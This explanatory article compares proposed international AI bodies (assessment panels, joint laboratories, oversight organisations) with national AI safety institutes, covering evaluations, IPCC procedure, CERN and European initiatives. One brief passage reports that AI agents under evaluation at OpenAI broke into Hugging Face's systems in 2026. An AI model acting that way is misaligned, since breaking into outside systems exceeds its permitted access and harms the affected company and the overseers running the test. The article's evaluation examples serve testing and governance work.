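# Proposals for an international AI research body, compared with national AI safety institutes

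## The kinds of body proposed and the terms used

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and governments have proposed an international scientific body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, or on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023 (the 2023 summit) did not create such a body. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced a national office to test AI models, and other countries followed. The main question is whether one international body or each state should find out what advanced AI can do.

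Much of the argument about an "international AI body" is muddled because people use the phrase for organisations with quite different jobs. In September 2026, world leaders were still far apart on how to govern AI internationally. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. US President Donald Trump said that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to be able to audit the models it uses, so that it need not depend on a few private companies. Trump's objection was to control, which a body that only studied AI models would not exercise.

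The argument for working together is that the risks cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, pointed out that people can use or misuse an AI product from another country, so a state's own rules may fail to protect even its own population. The argument for working alone is more practical. Some tests involve security secrets, and a company might show an unreleased model to one government it trusts and balk at showing it to forty. In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands has posted in full. They agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself. (The same text also circulates as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), after the French president's office.)

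### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify changes quickly. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, repair a program and answer questions about chemistry. Nobody can fully predict what such a model will be able to do, so even its developer has to find out by testing it.

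An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computers without human help. The evaluators build a practice network of ten machines with known weaknesses, disconnect it from the internet and put a file on the innermost machine. They give the model a command line, tell it to fetch the file and let it work for a fixed time. They run the test twenty times, resetting everything between runs, because a model's behaviour varies. If it fetches the file in six runs, its success rate is 30%. The evaluators also record how far it got in the other fourteen, because a model that keeps reaching the ninth machine is more worrying than one that never leaves the first.

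That 30% depends on the test as well as the model. With better tools, or twice the time, the same model might succeed in twelve runs. Evaluators therefore adjust their instructions and tools until they think the model is performing close to its best, a process they call capability elicitation. Two teams that do this differently can report different figures for the same model, which is a problem if each state does its own testing. National testing offices have formed an international network partly to deal with this, and in 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British office, AISI, the guidance covers defining a test's purpose, choosing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), making settings and scoring comparable, eliciting capabilities, and deciding which logs to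 keep.

The evaluators can also use the practice network for the other two kinds of evaluation. To learn what the model tends to do, they could declare one machine off limits and see whether the model enters it anyway. To test safeguards, they could try to talk the version meant for the public into attacking, which it should refuse to do.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside party before the developer releases a model. The timing matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Testing also carries risks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific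 Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

### Three designs for an international body

An assessment panel reviews existing research for governments and does no experiments of its own. Its experts report what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree. The precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ho and colleagues cite a recent IPCC assessment in which 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Similar panels exist for biodiversity and the ozone layer.

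A panel for AI has a harder start than its climate counterpart because it can only summarise existing research. In 2023 Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, and suggested that a panel might have to encourage more by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. The UN body of 40 experts that examined the Hugging Face incident is a panel of this kind.

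A joint laboratory is a research centre that several states fund and that does its own experiments. It needs money, computing power, engineers and frontier models to work on. It produces new findings, such as ways to measure what a model can do or training methods that make a model more reliable. The usual precedents are CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor project. The comparison with CERN is weaker on access to equipment. CERN built the machines its physicists use, but an AI laboratory that did not train its own frontier models would have to borrow them from companies, which have commercial secrets to protect.

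How much this matters depends on the research. Ho and colleagues thought outsiders could develop evaluations well enough by sending a model questions over the internet and reading its answers. Studying a model's inner mechanisms requires access to model weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model.

An oversight body is an international organisation that sets standards and judges whether states or companies meet them. It relies on agreed rules, reports from those who must follow them and, in the stronger versions, inspectors' observations. The most readily cited precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does this for nuclear material. A milder precedent is the Paris Agreement on climate, under which states report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against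 money laundering, are also milder. They monitor whether countries adopt suitable rules and in some cases whether they enforce them. For AI, the most intrusive version that Ho and colleagues discuss would detect and inspect large data centres. They add that more intrusive monitoring will be harder for states to agree on.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. This is a tentative proposal for an oversight body. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20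 not to build anything* that a White House official had already said the United States would press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies.

### The classification of Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues wrote in July 2023, before any of these bodies existed. The eleven authors came from universities and from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies such bodies would deal with. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN panel. The group started with the jobs that might need doing internationally, then asked what sort of organisation could do them.

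They listed eight jobs in two groups. The first group is research, development and diffusion: doing safety research, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The second is rulemaking and enforcement: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They combined these jobs into four types of institution, which match the three designs only roughly.

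| Type in Ho and colleagues | Main work | Precedents | Main obstacles | Matching design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC; biodiversity and ozone panels | Political pressure; thin research base | Assessment panel |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research | CERN, ITER | Access to models; drawing researchers away from companies | Joint laboratory |
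| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop frontier AI and spread access to it | Gavi (vaccines), the Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spread of dangerous technology; weak infrastructure and training in poorer countries | None exactly; nearest to a joint laboratory |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA, ICAO, FATF | Persuading states to join; fast-moving risks; deciding which systems to cover | Oversight body |

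Ho and colleagues classify the Governance Organization entirely under rulemaking and enforcement, so it is not a research body. It would need good science, but it could get that from a panel or a laboratory without running experiments itself.

The Collaborative is harder to classify because its work counts as research and development in Ho and colleagues' scheme, but its main product is access to AI systems. It might buy or build these systems and offer them to countries that the market serves badly. A state could join for that access and care little about the systems' risks. Still, Ho and colleagues expected a Collaborative to do safety research too, and thought that with more resources it could become a leading Safety Project. It is therefore worth asking whether a proposed "CERN for AI" would study other people's models or build its own.

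Ho and colleagues did not claim that their grouping was the best one, and they left open whether existing organisations could take on the work. They thought the Commission and the Safety Project were the most natural pair to combine, since a panel that lacks evidence could commission experiments and a laboratory could summarise the field as it worked. The UN panel has no laboratory. National offices do most of the public testing, but the table omits them because Ho and colleagues were classifying international bodies. They thought a taskforce that the British government was then planning might grow into a multilateral research effort, but it became the UK's national institute.

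### National institutes

A national institute is a government office that evaluates advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its daily work resembles that of a joint laboratory with a single owner, since it hires engineers, runs experiments and has to get models from the companies that make them. The UK institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The US government also announced its institute in November 2023, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both belong to the network, the group of institutes that formed in November 2024. AISI lists the other members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union, which is not a country and so makes the term "national" slightly inexact.

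AI safety institutes lack the powers of a regulator. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer hands over its trial data, but an institute that finds something alarming in a model can only tell the developer and ministers, and somebody else must decide what to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the UK institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. They nevertheless call it highly effective and credit its pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, though they warn that its voluntary access to models has come under threat.

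Germany decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute but has not yet chosen a host city. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, thinks that choice matters far less than three other open questions: what the institute may do, how it will fit with existing agencies, and who will act when its staff find something dangerous.

### Sequence of events, 2023 to December 2026

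- July 2023: Ho and colleagues publish their classification.
- October 2023: The UN Secretary-General convenes a High-Level Advisory Body on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments and companies meet at the 2023 summit.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom and the United States announce their institutes.
- April 2024: The two countries sign a memorandum on testing AI models together.
- May 2024: Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit agree to form a network of institutes.
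- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- November 2024: The network forms.
- January 2025: The first International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2025: The UK institute changes its name.
- June 2025: The US institute changes its name.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI.
- December 2025: The network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
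- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears.
- June 2026: Germany decides to create a national institute.
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel releases its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
- July 2026: The network meets in Seoul as it completes its first best-practice guidance.
- 21 September 2026: Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission publish the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
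- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council holds a high-level meeting on AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration.
- 30 November 2026: The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, makes AI oversight central to the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).
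- December 2026: G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami.

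## The case for a global panel to assess the science

An assessment panel is the least ambitious of the three designs and probably the easiest for states to accept. There are four arguments for creating one, but most of them would support a joint laboratory equally well. Advocates therefore need further reasons to prefer a panel, and they mostly draw these from the IPCC's record.

### Why states might share their science

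Governments need agreed facts before they can agree on policy. Suppose one delegation believes that AI models can already help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and another believes they cannot. The two will disagree about rules even if they fear epidemics equally, and bargaining will not help much because they disagree about the evidence. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt argued in a newspaper article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman 2023), that lawmakers first had to learn what AI is, how fast it is moving and where the main risks lie.

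The legal scholar Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, describes much the same idea as a cycle. Researchers identify a technology's risks, lawmakers act on the findings, and the new rules fund research into whatever remains unclear. His model is car safety in the United States. Insurers and governments collect accident reports, engineers design crash tests around the weaknesses they find, regulators tighten the standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. The cycle took decades to get going, and until then people learned about the dangers of cars mainly from crashes on the road.

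"Facts first" can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Suleyman and Schmidt warned against "over-regulating", and both had made careers in companies that AI rules would bind. Frazier's paper appeared in a series that Meta helped to fund, though Meta had no say in its topics or editing. But *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, calls for shared facts as a necessary step towards more serious regulation. The argument can be used for or against regulation, and it gives no reason to wait for a panel's report before acting on a risk that is already plain.

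Another argument for a panel is that no company or state should be the only judge of its own models. A company that tests its own model also wants to sell it. Frazier points out that OpenAI withheld some information about GPT-4 when it released the model, and he thinks it matters more that the company alone decided what to withhold. States have a milder version of this conflict of interest. The task force planning the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing facility for American researchers, wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI. The Chinese or Brazilian government would have grounds to doubt what such a facility reported about American models or their foreign rivals. Members of an international panel would bring these interests with them, but they would have to argue with people who had different ones.

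Most countries cannot build much AI expertise of their own. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, the share of people with AI doctorates who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to less than 20% by 2022, when more than 70% went to companies. A ministry in a small country cannot match company salaries, but it can read a panel's report and have some say in what the report covers.

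That say will mean little unless the panel includes authors from such countries, and the IPCC's record on this is mixed. Frazier notes that its first report had about a hundred authors, fewer than 20 of whom represented the Global South. The share has since risen to about 40%. In AI, some countries have hardly anyone to nominate, and Frazier suggests that an international body might first have to pay for regional research centres.

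Frazier uses these points to argue for doing AI risk research internationally. The research needs funding, expertise and independence, and he expects a national body to run short of all three. The American computing facility would have cost $2.6 billion and served about 19,000 users, while Meta alone was planning to spend billions on chips. It would have recruited from only one country's talent, and Congress would have wanted commercial results in return. Frazier also recalls that in 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding a giant particle collider while CERN was working on a similar machine for about an eighth of the cost.

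Frazier's argument about funding concerns the high cost of data and chips, so it supports a laboratory. Yet he prefers an "IPCC for AI" to a "CERN for AI", partly because it would need fewer resources, and a panel that reviews existing papers needs very few chips. Only his arguments about expertise and independence apply to a panel. Some of his doubts about national bodies have also held up better than others. The UK institute's record suggests that a rich state can do useful risk research alone, but such a state has more difficulty convincing a government that distrusts it.

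### Who pays: an illustrative example

The remaining argument is about cost. If one government discovers that a safeguard fails, thirty others can use the finding without taking it away from the first. Economists call such knowledge a public good, and a common problem with public goods is that each beneficiary would prefer that others pay for them.

In a hypothetical example, a study of an AI risk costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten countries. No country will fund it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 3. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays 1 and comes out 2 ahead. But a country does better still by not contributing if the other nine fund the study, at about 1.1 each, because it then gets the full 3 for free. If seven countries decline to contribute, the other three would owe about 3.3 each, which is more than the study is worth to them, so it doesn't get done. An international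 body with binding contributions is one way to prevent this.

If one of the ten values the study at 15, perhaps because the companies that build the models are on its territory, it pays the whole 10 and still gains 5. The other nine receive benefits worth 27 in total without paying anything, and no treaty is needed.

If this version were right, the countries with the most at stake would found institutes and the rest would wait for the results. The first part is about right, since the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, announced their institutes in the same month. But Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and several others set up or designated their own offices instead of waiting, and in 2026 Germany decided to do the same.

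The model's oversimplifications help to explain this. It assumes that all ten countries receive the finding and believe it, but an institute will keep some results secret because describing how to defeat a safeguard would show others how to do it. The model also leaves out what a country gains by doing the work itself, such as trained staff and a place in the network. The country that pays for the research also chooses the question, and Britain has little reason to find out whether an AI model's safeguards hold in Swahili, which matters a good deal in Kenya.

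Relying on a single country to pay also leaves some worthwhile studies unfunded. Suppose a second study also costs 10, and is worth 8 to the large country and 3 to each of the other nine. Its total value is 35, but the large country will not spend 10 to gain 8, so the study never happens. National institutes could do plenty of good research and still miss studies worth more than three times their cost.

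An international body can still lose much of its funding when one government withdraws. The IPCC has 195 member governments, but Frazier reports that only about 25 fund it, all voluntarily. When the first Trump administration stopped the American contribution in 2017, the panel lost $2 million, nearly half of its annual operating costs. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that another US withdrawal had put the budget under heavy pressure again. An AI panel that relied on voluntary contributions would have the same weakness.

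### How the IPCC produces a report

In each cycle, the IPCC publishes three large reports on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it, and then a shorter synthesis of all three. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out the steps for each large report.

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Member governments then agree on the outline, the schedule and the budget.
2. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's own officers (its Bureau) nominate authors. The Bureau chooses among them, looking for a mix of disciplines, regions, men and women, and newcomers and old hands.
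3. The authors write a first draft from the published literature, and outside experts comment on it. Experts put themselves forward for this.
4. The authors write a second draft together with a short Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the summary.
6. Government delegates meet and approve the summary line by line, with the authors in the room. They then accept the full report as a whole.

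The drafts of the IPCC's sixth assessment received 206,478 comments, according to its factsheet on review (IPCC, 2024). IPCC authors have to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the final report.

In line-by-line approval, the chair puts each sentence of the summary to the meeting. If a delegation objects to a word, the authors explain what the evidence supports, and the discussion continues until the governments agree. Governments do not review the underlying chapters this way, as these may run to thousands of pages. Instead they accept the chapters, which means acknowledging that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, according to the IPCC's approval factsheet (2024). After that, the authors may change the chapters only to correct small errors or to keep them consistent with the summary.

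Each cycle through the sixth took longer than the one before. The first took 21 months from the opening meeting to the synthesis report, and the sixth took nearly seven and a half years, according to *Q&A* (2026) by the climate news site Carbon Brief. The pandemic and an unusually large number of reports slowed the sixth. The seventh began in July 2023, and governments have agreed that its synthesis report should appear in 2029.

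### The International Panel on AI Safety

The best-known plan for an AI counterpart, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), came out on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit at Bletchley Park, and set out principles for the panel. Of its seven authors, Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, Schmidt had run Google, and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the proposal. The others were the political scientist Ian Bremmer, the historian Philip Zelikow and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND.

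The panel would regularly assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving, what risks it posed and when it might reach particular milestones. It would also track technical and policy measures against those risks. It would cover only safety and security, leaving matters such as copyright or employment to others. At first it would simply establish facts, using measures that everyone accepted.

Scientists would staff and lead the panel. Suleyman and Schmidt had said a week earlier that they wanted computer scientists and researchers in charge, with no political appointees or diplomats. Stable funding and members in many countries would make the panel independent. It would also protect companies' commercial secrets so that they would feel able to share detailed information.

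The panel would have no power to regulate or make policy. In their article, Suleyman and Schmidt also ruled out primary research and policy proposals, on the grounds that a more active role brings conflicts of interest. The seven authors expected a network of safety institutes to do research directly, alongside the panel, so they did not see a panel and national institutes as alternatives. Neither the British nor the American institute had opened at the time. The panel was also to help produce measures of AI progress where accepted ones were lacking, which is in some tension with the ban on research because developing a new measure usually takes experiments.

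The proposed panel's name was modelled on the IPCC's, and like the IPCC it would not conduct its own research, but governments would have little role in it. In the IPCC, governments nominate authors, agree the outline and approve the summary. The seven people who proposed the AI panel wanted as little political involvement as possible. They left open how to govern the panel, fund it and win broad international support.

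Frazier would consider that distance from governments a mistake. When states were planning the IPCC, American officials were reluctant to give authority over climate science to an international organisation made up mainly of scientists, and a version with scientists alone in charge proved unworkable. He concludes that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped produce, and that leaving them out gives them an excuse to ignore the result. Both sides have a point, and the choice depends on whether it seems worse to risk a panel run by scientists that is right but has no influence, or a panel including governments that has influence but says less.

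The Global AI Observatory, which Mulgan and colleagues proposed in July 2023, would have a broader role than the International Panel on AI Safety. It would keep a database of incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest effects, collect figures on spending and use, and run working groups on subjects such as jobs, education and health care. It would also publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years. Like the IPCC, it would take nominations for contributors from member organisations, including governments. Unlike the International Panel on AI Safety, it would offer governments policy options and even model laws, and it might set rules for access to models. These functions would move it from assessment towards oversight, and states willing to accept an annual report might well object to a register.

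### Objections to an IPCC for AI

AI changes faster than the IPCC can produce its reports. If an assessment cycle as long as the IPCC's last one had begun in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released, it would end in March 2030. The IPCC also stops accepting new papers one to three months before its authors finish the final draft. Governments then submit their last comments and meet to approve the report. A few months of new research seldom change the conclusions of climate science, but an AI company may release a new model in that time.

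Advocates can reply that the length of an assessment cycle is a choice. The first IPCC cycle took less than two years, and the International AI Safety Report, also a scientific assessment, came out twice in 13 months. Mulgan and colleagues wanted their observatory to assess new developments quickly, with contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens. The Carnegie Endowment and researchers at Oxford (2024) suggested dividing the work, because no single body can combine wide participation with speed. The UN would produce periodic reports with governments closely involved, and a smaller scientific group would assess extreme risks on a shorter schedule.

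This mostly answers the objection, but a panel that reported every year would probably have to pay its experts. IPCC authors are volunteers, and Frazier cites interviews in which they call the work "intense, stressful, and unsustainable" even though assessments come out only every six or seven years. AI experts also have well-paid alternatives.

A harder problem is that companies hold much of the evidence. The OECD essay *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* counts 51 notable AI models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities, and adds that the main developers publish almost nothing about their models' effects. The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed research. It can use industry reports after its authors check the reports' quality, but they cannot do this for material that companies have not released.

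Suleyman and Schmidt thought that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies share more information, even before any law required it. If companies didn't, the panel could still compile everything already public. Compiling public information is a modest and believable goal, but getting companies to share more depends on their goodwill. Confidential data would also make the panel's work harder to check. The IPCC earns trust by letting anyone trace its conclusions to published sources, whereas a panel that relied on confidential data would have to ask readers to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. National institutes might help, since they already see unreleased models, and the OECD essay suggests that they could act as go-betweens. They could pass on findings that a company would never send to a panel of forty nations, although the panel would then depend on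 the national bodies whose lack of impartiality it was supposed to make up for.

The IPCC process is also political. Governments have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" in IPCC outlines because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change, according to *governmental approval*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press. Another Cambridge chapter, *politics of approval*, describes the line-by-line session as governments' last chance to shape what the report means. Delegates often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

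The IPCC responds that the authors are in the room and make sure that every change agrees with the underlying report. This guards well against false statements but less well against omissions, since a summary that avoids an awkward term can still be accurate. The full chapters remain available to anyone who wants them. A government that has approved every line of a summary also cannot easily dispute it later, which is why Frazier thinks the benefits of official involvement outweigh its drawbacks.

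Recent events have strengthened this objection by showing that governments can also politicise a report by arguing about when it should appear. Many governments want all three of the IPCC's next large reports in 2028, in time for a global review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for some of them to come later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and that it also left the panel without an agreed budget. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the work on physical science, called the panel's cheerful press release on the deal "misleading".

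Some of the motives for a slower pace are reasonable. Kenya's representative says that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish and comment. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that supporters of a slower pace also fear that fitting the reports to a diplomatic calendar would itself politicise the science. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion were also legitimate. The IPCC's authors kept writing in the meantime. Even so, a body that decides by consensus lets a few members delay everyone else, and a three-year delay would damage a report on AI far more than one on climate. The founders of an AI panel could fix its publication dates in its charter, so that governments could argue about the text but not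 the schedule.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any IPCC-style panel for AI. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* relays criticisms that the IPCC overstates risks and understates uncertainty, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. It also warns that companies could end up needing an AI panel's approval before selling their models. CEI published the piece after Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced an international expert panel at the 2023 summit.

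IPCC procedure gives dissenters some protection. Under the IPCC (2024) rules, senior reviewers must ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains. Authors state how confident they are in each main finding, and a sceptic can register as a reviewer and later read the authors' reply. The approval process also weakens the charge of built-in pessimism, because governments that would prefer a milder report can challenge every line of the summary. CEI's criticism of how authors are chosen is stronger, because governments nominate them and help elect the Bureau that selects them. Its worry about approving models does not apply to the International Panel on AI Safety, because the proposal for that panel rules out any regulatory power.

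The objection is still partly right, because AI researchers disagree far more than climate scientists do. Their estimates of when AI will reach a given level of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. A panel that pressed them into a single view would mislead governments about how much anyone knows. It would do better to publish the range of estimates and explain why they differ.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, doubt that founding new bodies is realistic, because states see AI as a source of economic and military advantage and so distrust one another's offers to cooperate. The international institutions that might ease this distrust are already numerous, slow and overlapping, and each new one risks adding to the confusion. Roberts and colleagues also point out that the IPCC grew out of decades of cooperation among climate scientists, and that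 AI has no such history. They would rather coordinate and strengthen existing organisations, and suggest the OECD as a stopgap source of expert advice on AI's economic and social effects, perhaps with a G20 mandate so that non-member countries would take it seriously. They also consider the UK institute for this role, but note that Britain set it up alone and that other countries received it coolly.

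Their comparison with climate policy gives a panel more support than this suggests. They admire how climate policy moved from one grand bargain to action by many governments, cities and companies after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. But they call the IPCC a cornerstone of that arrangement, and they say AI most urgently needs an expert body to set common goals. They thought a UN body would be desirable in that role but doubted that states could create one. The General Assembly established its scientific panel on AI about a year and a half later. Their preferred alternative has become less likely because the United States, which opposes new AI oversight bodies in the G20, might not welcome even a request for advice there.

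## The case for a joint international laboratory

A joint laboratory could run the experiments that an assessment panel has to leave to others. Its advocates nearly always cite CERN, which is a good precedent for one kind of AI laboratory but not for another.

### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty in 1953, and it took effect a year later. Chatham House, a London think tank that analysed the "CERN for AI" idea in 2024, explains that the treaty gives CERN the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, and that governments fund the laboratory directly. Chatham House thinks these arrangements protect CERN from political pressure better than any national laboratory could be protected.

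Each member state sends two delegates to the Council that runs CERN, one representing its government and one representing its scientists. Each state has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. Contributions follow national income, so Germany pays many times what Estonia pays but has the same vote. Chatham House counted 23 members, and Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. The members contribute a total of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year.

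That money pays for machines that the members share and for the about 2,500 staff who build and run them. Most of the more than 10,000 physicists who use the machines stay on the payroll of their home universities. The universities also helped build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, which took scientists and engineers from hundreds of institutions a decade.

The treaty keeps CERN out of military work and obliges it to make its results generally available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software behind the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented.

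### Why governments agreed to it

After the Second World War, European governments wanted to rebuild their science, and eminent physicists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied them for a shared laboratory. An accelerator cost more than any one government could afford, and a partly built one would have been useless. No company wanted to build one because its discoveries couldn't be sold, which also meant that governments gave up very little by agreeing to publish them.

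AI meets few of these conditions. A government can buy a hundred AI chips or a hundred thousand, depending on its budget. Chatham House sees this as an advantage because a laboratory that adds chips in batches can grow much faster than one that has to dig a tunnel for an accelerator. But it also lets a rich state start on its own. Companies already own far more computing power than any public laboratory, and their results are commercially valuable and occasionally dangerous. The condition that still holds is that smaller countries cannot afford a leading AI laboratory, just as they could not afford an accelerator in 1954.

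### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

The most modest proposal is for a safety research laboratory that studies models built by companies. It would have its own computers, and the companies would give it access to their most advanced systems and to information about how they trained them. According to Chatham House, its supporters include Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, who thinks such a laboratory could take safety research further than any one company or country. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, likes the idea of research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. The laboratory would produce benchmarks for robustness, tools for auditing models and datasets for detecting harmful biases. It resembles the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described.

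A much bigger proposal is for a public laboratory that trains frontier models itself. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay he wrote in late 2024 after leaving OpenAI, wants countries and companies to merge their efforts in one civilian project, which would in time become the world's leading AI developer. He sets out four steps:

1. The partners design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
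2. They pool their safety research and agree on a plan for making AI more capable without losing control of it.
3. They combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets, and build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They spread the benefits around the world, partly by offering smaller or weaker versions of the model.

The steps would overlap, but Brundage insists on the order. If the partners advanced AI before securing their data centres, somebody would probably steal the result. He also gives a moral reason for sharing the project. Since a superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, everyone should benefit from it, and its builders should answer to more people than one company's shareholders or one country's citizens.

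The third use of the name is in the European Union. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had proposed a "CERN for AI" that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe, roughly a regional version of Brundage's laboratory. So far, the European Commission has set up only a research funding programme under that label.

CERN is a closer precedent for the safety laboratory than for Brundage's project. CERN gives scientists a machine they could not otherwise use, and the safety laboratory would do much the same if companies cooperated. Brundage's project would have to overtake or absorb some of the richest companies in the world, which is unlike anything CERN had to do.

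### The European plans in December 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024 while seeking a second term. The research-policy news service Science|Business reports that the Commission plans to keep the promise through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE links existing facilities and has no central laboratory. Its core is a series of grant calls worth €107 million, about a twelfth of what CERN's members pay in a year.

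The European Commission launched the RAISE pilot in November 2025, and its announcement, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), calls it a "virtual institute". One half of the programme helps scientists in other fields use AI, and the other funds research on AI itself. ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) shows that RAISE was still a pilot and recruiting its academic advisers at the end of August 2026. RAISE may be very useful to a biologist who needs computing time, but it doesn't give anyone a way to examine an unreleased frontier model.

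A newer project is much closer to a laboratory. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it will be non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models and make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese suppliers.

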